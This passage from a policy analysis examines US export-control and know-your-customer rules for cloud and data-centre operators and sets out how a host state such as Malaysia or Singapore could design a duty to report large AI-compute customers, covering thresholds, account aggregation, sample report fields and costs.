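The operator would also log the IP address, date and time of each sign-in to use or manage the account. It would verify the customer's identity, repeat the check periodically and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. It would need a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when it could not establish who the customer was.

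These duties would depend on the operator's nationality, so they would apply to an American company's data centre in Jakarta as well as one in Virginia. The definition of an American company includes foreign branches but does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which could matter to a host state because it usually deals with a local subsidiary. Megaspeed, Datasection and Nscale are not American, so the rule would not cover their own data centres abroad. Most of its requirements would also not apply to a customer whose owners were all American, however large its training runs.

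The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who either holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The second test can cover someone who controls a company through several smaller shareholders. But because only individuals count as beneficial owners, an operator could fill in every required field for Apex, including the people who control it, perhaps without recording Alibaba's name.

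Resellers would have to follow the same procedures. An American operator would have to ensure that each foreign reseller of its service ran its own identification programme, and would have ten days to give Commerce a copy of that programme on request. If the operator knew that a reseller had not corrected a failing, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would give the reseller a strong reason to identify its customers, but their names would still be in the reseller's files.

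Commerce would normally receive a description of the checks but not the customers' names, which each operator would keep in case investigators asked for them. Each operator would certify its programme once a year, reporting how it verified identities, how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify.

The draft rule would also require operators to report when a foreign customer paid to train a large model that could help with hacking, fraud or similar activity online. It sets no FLOP threshold. The Commerce Department would publish the technical conditions separately, so it could update them without rewriting the rule. The department could excuse an operator with a good anti-abuse programme from the identification duties, but not from the training reports.

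This rule comes closer than any other US rule described here to what a host state needs, because its reports would link a named customer to a training run. The operator would still have to recognise the run. Each operator would have to tell Commerce what tools it used to recognise such runs, and an operator with poor tools might have little to report.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, more than a year after Commerce published it. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that provided the legal basis for the training reports. The identification duties kept their legal basis because they came from an earlier order, issued in January 2021. A host state can copy the rule's wording, but it should not assume that US law already makes American operators keep these records.

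### Customer checks as a condition of selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required customer checks, this time because it was about to let more chips into China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States of Nvidia's H200 and of similar or weaker chips. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for these chips, but under the new rule it considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a series of conditions.

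Several of the conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely:

1. The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks and send it to BIS. The checks have to keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on US blacklists.
2. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
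3. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on the weights (the learned parameters) of a model trained on them to a user missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
4. The exporter must also verify that no barred user will get remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

The second condition improves on most ownership checks because it covers who will use the computing power as well as who will own the hardware. It is also fragile, because the tenant tells the Chinese buyer, the buyer tells the exporter, and the exporter tells BIS, so a false answer from the tenant can reach BIS. BIS promises to routinely confirm the relevant parts of each application, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But the rule does not require an independent auditor to verify the list of users, although it does require an independent American laboratory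 to test how fast the chips are.

The list also records plans made before export. The rule itself does not require the list to be updated when the buyer finds new customers, although BIS could add that requirement to an individual licence.

The rule changes little for data centres in third countries. BIS still refuses licences by default for chips going to a Chinese company's site in a country such as Malaysia. The rule gives Malaysian officials no new information, but it does give them a precedent for asking operators to name their remote users.

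### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely closed the rental route on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. The rule applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order on terminology, but it deals with ordinary AI chips such as Nvidia's.

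The licence is still for moving chips and not for renting them out. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips within a country if it has "knowledge" of three things about where they will go:

- The chips will be in a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives outsiders access to its computing power.
- A customer that gets this access, directly or indirectly, has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and it includes China.
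- The access is to a "significant" amount of computing power.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, which officials can add up across chips; 12 million is about 760 of Nvidia's H200s. Smaller rentals remain outside the rule, so Wiley describes the 2009 position as narrower but not entirely gone.

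"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an operator still can't protect itself by not asking.

**Headquarters and parents.** Nscale's contract at Glomfjord is with Spring (SG), but the rule also covers the customer's ultimate parent, reportedly ByteDance. The site's 2,304 B200 chips come to about seven times the threshold. Because the rule refers to headquarters, a group run from Hangzhou can't avoid it by registering in the Cayman Islands. The word "indirectly" should also cover a chain like the one from Megaspeed through Apex to Alibaba, if someone traces it.

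BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is wider than the licence test. A Singapore company with a Chinese minority shareholder might need no licence, but the operator would still have to find out about the shareholder. The requirement is also wider than the 2024 draft, which ignored stakes of less than 25% unless the holder controlled the company.

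The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" to prevent operators from staying below the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. For example, if a Chinese customer rents 500 H200s at each of two sites, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined computing power exceeds it.

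The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make attribution easier for a host state, since the computers serving the customers of most interest would be in known places. A customer could also respond by renting 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which a test based on how data centres are networked would probably miss.

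The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local hospitals and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers American chips that a foreign manufacturer builds into its own servers. US rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but this rule makes no such allowance.

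Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Large tenants may therefore leave a host state, or change their names, within a few months. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some tenants will presumably stay.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products a shop displays or which video plays next, because it does not see the same threat in them. For the first time, the type of workload can determine whether a licence is required. ByteDance runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems and also trains language models. Nscale may not need a licence if the Glomfjord chips are used only to recommend videos, but it does need one if they are used to train a chatbot.

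An operator would have trouble telling exempt work from other work. Companies train recommender systems as well as run them, so a classifier that separates training from inference wouldn't identify the exempt work. The same chips could also run a video recommender in the evening and train a language model overnight. An operator would probably rely on the customer's declaration, backed by a contract that limits what the customer may run.

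### Five countries that need a licence for almost any customer

Under the rule, exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's tenants are. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk that chips sold to them will be diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

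Trade statistics provide some evidence for this concern. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. It notes that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. This is good evidence that expensive servers are reaching China indirectly, but it doesn't identify the companies that sent them. The statistics also don't cover rented chips, which never cross the border into China.

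Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the required reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. Amazon could therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same servers would have to apply for one.

The exemption covers only the licence that depends on the destination. An American operator in Malaysia that rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company still needs a licence under the remote-access part of the rule, so Oracle would need one for its reported deal with Tencent. It is less clear whether foreign operators with American customers need a licence. Datasection, a Japanese company, plans a site near Bangkok for a single US-based customer, and whether it needs a licence may depend on which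 of the two counts as the end user of the chips.

If the exemption works as BIS intends, American hyperscalers will find it easier than their rivals to add capacity in these five countries. The host governments could then identify the operator more easily, but they would also depend more on companies that keep customer records in the United States.

### The objections and BIS's answer

Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the BIS rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would not want BIS to treat its old contracts as violations. The firm also expects disputes about the 12 million threshold and about how to add up linked sites, and it encourages companies to comment on both.

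The commercial effects appeared quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. Some of this may be a reaction to the Megaspeed investigation and to pressure on Nvidia from Congress, which both came within a few weeks of the rules. In Malaysia, which has attracted almost US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, analysts expect closer scrutiny to slow growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

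In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the United States already restricts the shipment of these chips to certain countries, and that companies should not be able to get around the restriction by renting the same chips in a third country. BIS also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made the same case more bluntly in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited the gap for years. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the suspicions about Megaspeed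 were part of the background.

The basic argument is hard to fault, since a ban on shipping chips to Shanghai achieves much less if a Chinese company can train the same model on the same chips in Johor. But it doesn't settle where the threshold should be or what operators must do about contracts they signed under the old opinions. The argument also applies to a case the rule doesn't cover. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because this doesn't require exporting chips. US officials can at least inspect those sites themselves, but the companies get the same computing power.

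### What a host state gets from these rules

US officials would receive different information under each rule, and the host state appears in none of them:

| Rule | Customers it covers | Who checks them | What reaches Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of American operators | The operator and its foreign resellers | A yearly description of the checks, reports of large training runs, and names on request |
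| January 2026 | Remote users, tied to eight listed places, of chips exported to China | The buyer in China, on the exporter's behalf | A description of the checks and a list of these users |
| November 2026, remote access | Large customers tied to Macau or the D:5 countries | The exporter and the data centre | A licence application, if the customer needs one |
| November 2026, five countries | The company receiving the chips | The exporter | A licence application, or a report if the recipient is American |

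Under this system, operators don't have to report most of their customers. If an American start-up, a French bank and an Indonesian ministry each trained a model over the European threshold in the same Malaysian data centre, the remote-access rule would require no application for any of them, because none has a parent in a listed country. The operator would have to check their ownership but, once satisfied, could keep the results in its own files.

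Even when an operator applies for a licence, the rule's test is based on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it can use. The workload matters only for the recommender exemption, so BIS need not learn whether the customer has trained a model, how large the model is or what it can do.

A host government has no right to see the application either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the public release of such documents unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The US government may share information with a friendly government, but at its own discretion and pace.

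At the same time, the rule makes it riskier for a host government not to know who its cloud operators' customers are. BIS says that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies and people who take part in evasion, or temporarily ban exports to them. The announcement doesn't define toleration. A government that has never asked its operators about their customers would struggle to show that it didn't tolerate what those customers were doing, and US officials could be judging it from licence files it has never seen.

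This gives a host government a practical reason to collect the information itself, even if it has no interest in enforcing American policy. The rule also makes collection easier, because operators and their suppliers now have to investigate the ownership of large customers anyway, and the host can ask for the results. However, a government that holds the names can no longer say it didn't know them, and the US government may ask it to act.

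Malaysia's government said in November that data centres must follow the US rules, CNA reported. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, describes an advisory the government was preparing for operators after the United States took action against entities in the country. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An advisory about blacklisted companies will help operators avoid companies the United States has already identified. To find others before the United States does, Malaysia would have to ask operators about all their large customers, including those with no visible connection to China.

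## Writing a customer-reporting duty for a host state

A government has to write a law to ask operators about all their large customers. The drafter must decide who reports, on which customers, above what size, with which facts, how often and to whom. Egan and Heim proposed a complete scheme to the US government in 2023. When the U.S. Department of Commerce published its own draft rule in 2024, the cloud industry replied with detailed objections. Many of these concern checking huge numbers of ordinary accounts, which a host state doesn't need to do, but others apply to any reporting duty, however narrow.

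### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige a bank to establish who its clients are and to keep checking. Their version for cloud operators works like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and reviewing the figure regularly.
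2. Each operator counts its customers' chip-hours and sets warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the operator identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and compares the answers with official registers. It also asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing these checks loses access.
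4. The operator keeps watching for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project, or signs of training from a customer that declared only inference.
5. The operator reports the customer to the government only if it fits a "high-risk" profile. This might include companies on a blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models needed.

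In 2023 such a threshold would have covered only a handful of models, so Egan and Heim expected the cost to be low. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing or an enormous amount.

A host state can copy most of this, but it should drop the high-risk profile. An American laboratory with well-known owners might fit the profile only if it asked for far more computing than today's leading models needed, so the host might not learn that the laboratory was training a frontier model of ordinary size there. The suggested profile also reflects American foreign policy, and Malaysia or Brazil may worry about different countries. It is simpler to have operators report every customer above the threshold and let officials decide which ones matter.

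### Who reports

The landlord is the easiest party to find, but it knows the least. In one worked example in the Commerce Department's draft, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in a building someone else owns. The American company has to report the training run, but the building's owner does not. A host state could still ask landlords for a yearly list of the operators in their buildings and the power each has contracted for, which would reveal operators that had failed to register.

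The operator should be the main reporter, because it assigns the chips and bills for them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, objected that operators cannot monitor customers' workloads and would have to rely on what customers told them. The objection is mostly right about the content of workloads, but operators do know their size, since any operator knows that it has rented someone 3,000 GPUs. The duty should therefore separate what the operator has measured from what the customer has told it, and hold the operator responsible only for the measurements and for asking the questions. The coalition also asked for permission to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models.

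Resellers need their own reporting duty. Under the Commerce draft, a foreign reseller would have 15 days to report a large training run to the American operator, and the operator would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The coalition pointed out that customer details are among a reseller's most valuable commercial information, and that giving them to the company that owns the infrastructure could undercut the reseller's business. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, added that operators can't see into a reseller's systems, so they can't judge whether it is making an honest effort.

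A host could meet both objections by having the reseller file directly with the authority. The reseller would give the operator only a receipt number, and the operator would refuse to supply large capacity without one. Each company in the chain would name its own customer until one of them declared that it used the computing itself. Under such a rule, if the reported Megaspeed deals went ahead, Speedmatrix would have had to name Apex, and Apex would have had to name whoever used the chips. Officials could also check that the number of chips each company reported renting out matched the number it had rented.

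### Asking the developer instead

The European Union's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the model's developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

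The developer knows how much of its computing went into one model and how much into experiments, and it can add up the computing used in a run that it split among three clouds in four countries. No operator can find out either of these things. If every developer were honest and subject to the Act, a host would hardly need reports from the operators.

But the duty covers only models that companies place on the European market. A company that trained a model in Finland for customers in Asia might not have to notify the Commission, and the Act excludes purely military models. The duty also depends on the model rather than the place of training, so a company in California could notify the Commission of a model without Finland learning that the chips were in Finland. Inference requires no notification, even if a customer uses 50,000 chips for it.

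The main weakness of relying on developers' own reports is that developers have the most to hide. Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing reasons to obscure their activities, and that neither the EU AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order included a practical way to spot-check them. They propose using cloud operators' records to supplement rules for developers, not replace them.

BSA suggested a compromise in which foreign customers report their own computing to the government and the operator only checks that they have. This is cheap and doesn't require the operator to look into its customers' activities. But it makes no use of what the operator independently knows about them, so a shell company can pass the check by filing a form.

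A host would do better to collect the operator's and the customer's reports under one reference number. If an operator reported that a customer could have performed 10^25 FLOP and the customer declared a single model trained with 10^24 FLOP, officials would know to ask about the difference. It might come from inference or failed experiments, but the customer would have to explain it.

### Which customers

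The 2024 US draft applied only to foreign customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and BSA both noted that an operator can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. A host state can avoid this problem by making size the test instead of nationality. An American laboratory, a local bank and a Singapore shell company would then answer the same questions.

The draft also defined cloud services very broadly, as any service that provides basic computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". The coalition feared that this would include blogging platforms and private browsing services. A host state can instead define the service as one that gives customers the use of AI accelerators, which would exclude most blogging platforms.

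BSA wanted to exclude managed platforms and finished software. The exclusion makes sense for chatbot users, since the company that runs the chatbot is the one using the chips. It makes less sense for a managed training service, where the operator maintains the software but the customer decides what to train. Heim and colleagues draw a similar line, including platforms flexible enough for the customer to define the work and excluding services that offer only ready-made models.

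Operators should also have to list their own AI divisions as customers. Government customers are harder to deal with. A host would want to know about a tenant such as a foreign defence ministry, but BSA's suggested exemption for governments that pose little risk could leave out both the ministry and its contractors. A host could instead have a smaller group of officials handle reports on government customers.

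Some critics of the 2024 draft thought that identifying customers would achieve little. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from several trade associations, made this argument and cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached the same conclusion. Outside industry, *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, also stressed the downsides of using identity checks to deter abuse of cloud services.

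Their main concern was hackers, who can rent a few cheap servers under a stolen name and abandon them a week later. A customer that wants 3,000 GPUs has to negotiate a contract and pay millions of dollars, so the evidence about hackers is a poor guide to how well checks would work on large customers. Even BSA, which opposed much of the draft, thought KYC requirements could play "an important role" if they were aimed at the most capable models.

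### What triggers a report

The Commerce draft set no size threshold for reporting large models that could help hackers. The coalition objected that almost any model could help a criminal with something, so operators would have to report every foreign customer that worked on AI. Over-reporting would also harm the regulator, because the few important reports would be lost among thousands of others.

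The reporting duty should use a numerical threshold that the operator can calculate. BSA asked for one and suggested 10^26 FLOP, but conceded that such a threshold would include some harmless large jobs and miss powerful small models. A host state could base its threshold on the capacity a customer reserves, the FLOP it uses or the money it spends.

An operator knows how much capacity a customer has reserved when it signs the contract, before any work begins. Egan and Heim note that large orders usually go through a sales team, because GPUs are hard to get in large numbers and customers want them close together. The customer can't disguise the number of chips reserved, and that number doesn't depend on numerical precision or idle time.

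The November 2026 US rule offers a ready-made figure of 12 million TPP, as Morrison Foerster set out. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives about 15,800 TPP. The threshold in chips is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

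If a customer runs them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of top speed, the total is:

760 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25, which the same chips would take almost 13 months to reach. A customer would need about 3,250 H100s to reach it in 90 days. A trigger of 12 million TPP would therefore give a host early warning of large training runs, but it would also cover many customers that never come close to 10^25.

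It would be easy to evade if it applied to each account separately. Suppose five companies with the same owner each open an account and rent 700 H100s for 90 days:

| | Each account | All five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 700 | 3,500 |
| TPP | 11.1 million | 55.3 million |
| FLOP in 90 days at 40% of top speed | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Above 12 million TPP? | No | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | No | Yes |

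Under a per-account trigger, nobody would report any of these companies, although together they could train a model above the European threshold. The law should therefore require the operator to count accounts as one customer if they have the same parent, controlling owner, payer or administrators, or if their servers regularly exchange large amounts of data. This will sometimes combine unrelated customers, such as two start-ups whose bills the same investor pays. The mistake does little harm because it leads only to a report, in which the operator can explain the connection.

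If the five accounts are with five different operators, no operator can add them up. The authority would have to do it, so it would need reports on customers below the main trigger. A host could add a lower tier at 3 million TPP, about 190 H100s, with a form that covers only the customer's name, owner, payer and number of chips. Someone who wanted 3,250 chips without appearing in either tier would then need at least 18 accounts that nobody could connect. The lower tier would cover some universities and medium-sized companies, so the host should ask operators how many customers it would include before setting the threshold.

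A threshold based only on capacity ignores how long a customer uses that capacity. A customer that kept 700 H100s for three years would stay under 12 million TPP but could still perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim's trigger, the total FLOP a customer has used, would cover this case. It also matches the safety rules, which are based on FLOP.

The disadvantage is that the total becomes clear only as the work proceeds, which is why Egan and Heim propose early warnings. The operator also has to assume how efficiently the chips ran, as in any compute accounting. The total also includes much more than the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the computing of that run, so a developer whose total reached 10^25 might have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^24 to train the finished model.

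Where the threshold is set matters more than these details. At BSA's 10^26 operations, the five companies, with 3,500 H100s between them, could work together for more than two years before anyone had to report them.

**Money spent.** Every billing system records spending, and a spending trigger works for any make of chip. But prices change, and large customers negotiate discounts. With a trigger of $10 million, a customer paying $4 an hour for each H100 could perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP before the operator had to report the customer. At $2 an hour, it could perform twice as much. Some customers don't pay in the ordinary way. In one of the Commerce Department's examples, an American company provides part of its investment in a foreign company as credits for its own cloud. Spending is more useful for connecting accounts than for deciding which ones to report.

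The duty should probably combine capacity and FLOP. An operator would report any customer that contracted for more than 12 million TPP or whose total FLOP reached half the European threshold, whichever came first. The customer with 700 H100s would reach the second limit after about seven months.

The host should put these numbers in a regulation because it can change a regulation more easily than a statute. Egan and Heim expect better training methods to require a lower threshold over time, although society might also become better at coping with powerful models, which would justify a higher one. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the Commerce Department's plan to set its technical conditions without a public consultation. The complaint is fair, and a host can meet it by consulting operators before each change.

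### What it would cost

The coalition's strongest evidence was about cost and time. The Commerce Department had estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A 2022 survey of global banks found that a review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

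These figures come from opponents of the rule, and the bank survey is by Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. Even so, the Commerce estimate looks far too low for any customer with a complicated ownership structure. But the coalition was thinking of a system that would check everyone who signed up, using software to examine identity documents. A small operator with four customers above 12 million TPP could instead email each of them a set of questions.

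Renting 760 H100s for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $3.3 million, so even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.2%. A student who rents one GPU would pay nothing, because the duty wouldn't apply. The 210-day delay is a more serious problem than the money, since few AI companies would wait that long for their chips. The host should set a time limit for the checks. If one minority shareholder is still unidentified when it expires, the host should let the operator proceed and note the gap in the report.

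Penalties also affect the cost. Under the US draft, an operator could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for wilful violations. BSA considered the criminal penalties disproportionate. An operator facing them would be tempted to report every customer to be safe. But operators may not comply if they expect little or no penalty. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until one of them had to pay $500,000. A host could reserve its heavy penalties for operators that hide customers or falsify records, and promise not to punish an operator that used the official formula and asked the required questions but was lied to.

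### A sample report

Here is how an operator might report the five companies with 700 H100s each. The details are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Site 2, Johor | Operator knows |
| Accounts | Five account numbers, combined because one company pays for all of them | Operator knows |
| Chips | 3,500 H100s; 55.3 million TPP | Operator knows |
| Period and use | 1 January to 31 March 2027; 7.56 million chip-hours | Operator knows |
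| Possible computing | 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Operator estimates, assuming 30% to 50% of top speed |
| Use of the operator's sites abroad | 1,000 H100s in Japan | Operator knows |
| Payer | Example Holdings, by bank transfer | Operator knows who paid, but must ask where the money came from |
| Legal entities | Five company names and registration numbers | Operator must ask, and can check company registers |
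| Ultimate parent and its headquarters | Example Group, Country A | Operator must ask, and can check only in part |
| Main use | Training | Operator must ask, and can compare the answer with its measurements |
| Subtenants | None | Operator must ask; nobody can yet verify |
| Largest single training run | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Operator must ask; nobody can yet verify |
| Who will use the model | Example Group's own products | Operator must ask; nobody can yet verify |

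An official who received this would know which building and chips were involved and would have good evidence about the companies, but the answers at the bottom of the table are only statements. The declared run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP fits Egan and Heim's estimate that developing a model takes two to four times the computing of its final run. But a customer that had used all its computing on one model above the European threshold could declare the same number to hide it.

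Questions whose answers the host state can't verify are still worth asking. The answers give later investigators something to test, and a company that lies in writing takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take by staying silent.

The regulation should prescribe the formula for possible computing, including the assumed 30% to 50%. Otherwise two operators could report very different totals for identical customers. An operator that has measured the real figure could give that instead.

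The sample leaves out several things that the Commerce draft included. Reports under the draft would have described how the customer protected its model's weights and any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed them. BSA replied that operators generally can't see this. A government file on how well each developer guards its models would also be very useful to a thief. The draft's reports would also have contained credit card numbers and sign-in records. A host could leave these with the operator and request them when it had a reason.

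Trade secrets are harder to protect. USCBC (2024), an association of American companies that do business in China, argued that the information in the US reports was "confidential and proprietary". A rival who saw even the short sample would learn how much Example Group was spending on AI and perhaps when to expect its next model. The host can reduce the damage by asking for broad categories, such as "training" or "inference", rather than a description of the model. It can also bar officials by law from using the reports for any other purpose, including tax, procurement or helping a local competitor. These measures won't completely reassure a company that distrusts the host government.

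USCBC and BSA also argued that the reports would break the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies may disclose about their customers. BSA says an operator needs a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the information, before it can give customer records to a government body. The Act's ban on disclosing ordinary customer records covers disclosure to American government bodies, so it may not affect reports to a foreign host. The Act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, as BSA acknowledges, so a host can require operators to include consent to the report in every contract above the trigger.

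### How often

The first report should arrive before the customer gets access to its chips. The Commerce draft gave operators 15 days to report after the transaction, or after they learned of it. By then, a customer with enough chips could have trained a model above the European threshold and left.

BSA wanted operators to be able to open accounts before they finished checking identities, because customers who had to wait might choose a foreign competitor. This concern is reasonable for small accounts, but a host's rule wouldn't delay them. Large customers negotiate for weeks anyway. Every operator in the country would also face the same rule, so no local rival could offer a quicker start, though a customer might still go abroad.

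After that, the operator could send usage figures every quarter. Annual reports would come too late to be useful, since a 90-day training run could begin and end between two of them. BSA complained that yearly certifications under the US draft would mostly repeat what the government already knew, and that officials would need many new staff to read them. Quarterly figures could avoid this problem if they consist of a few numbers that software can produce and compare.

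The operator should report within 15 days, rather than at the end of the quarter, if it learns that a customer has a new owner, has begun to sublet its chips or has switched from inference to training. The US draft allowed the same 15 days to correct a report that turned out to be wrong.

Operators also need to know how long to keep their records. BSA wanted to replace the Commerce draft's minimum of two years with a maximum of 90 days, because stored personal information attracts thieves and many countries' privacy laws discourage keeping it. But a model may cause harm long after it is trained, and under a 90-day limit the evidence of who trained it could be gone before anyone asked for it. A host could require operators to delete copies of passports soon after checking them but keep the list of accounts, companies, chips and hours for several years.

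### Who receives the reports

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the US Commerce Department that would have its own technical staff and work with export-control, financial-crime and defence officials. They worried that operators would understand the technology much better than their regulator did. This problem will be worse for a small host state, which may have to recruit from the companies it supervises.

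The host state should choose carefully which agency houses the unit. An investment agency that owns part of a local cloud company would be a poor choice because it would receive the customer lists of that company's competitors. An intelligence service would have the skills to protect the information but would frighten customers away. CCIA's letter on the US draft warned that reports on large models would undermine trust in American operators, and customers have at least as much reason to be wary of a foreign host. BSA told the Commerce Department that broad demands for information would weaken America's case against similar demands by other governments. A host state that imposes a reporting duty is one of those governments, so it should expect Washington to object.

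A central authority that receives every operator's reports can look for customers that have split their work among operators, without showing the operators each other's customers. The operators could compare customer lists themselves, but Egan and Heim note that competition law may forbid rivals to exchange such information. They suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. This technique wouldn't match two shell companies with different names unless the lists also included their owners or payers.

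The drawback is that the duty creates a single register of who is training large models and where. BSA warned that storing information makes operators a target, and the warning applies more strongly to a government office that holds everyone's records. A spy with access to the register would learn which building to attack, and in which months, to steal a frontier model.

The host can make the register less useful to a thief by leaving out hall numbers, network plans and where customers store their models. It can also keep companies' names in one database and sites in another, link the two with a code, and record every time an official looks it up. An attacker would then have to break into both databases and obtain the code. The officials who add up accounts could do nearly all their work in the database of names, because they need to know who owns and pays for the chips but seldom which building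 the chips are in.

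## Obtaining reports from a foreign operator and checking them

A host state that has drafted a reporting duty still has to get truthful answers from a company whose records and senior managers may be in another country. It needs legal power over the operator and evidence to check the answers against. Singapore has recently given its regulator much of this power in a law that covers both data centres and clouds.

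### Singapore's new licences

Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs. The text introduced in September, Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), leaves the starting date to the minister. It creates two licences, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) will issue both:

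| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Whoever runs a site with at least 3 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment | Meet energy and water standards; report changes of ownership |
| Major infrastructure | Companies that serve others from a site of at least 10 MW; IaaS and similar clouds that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | Keep the service secure; plan for recovery; report serious incidents |

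About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the thresholds for the infrastructure licence, according to Lee.

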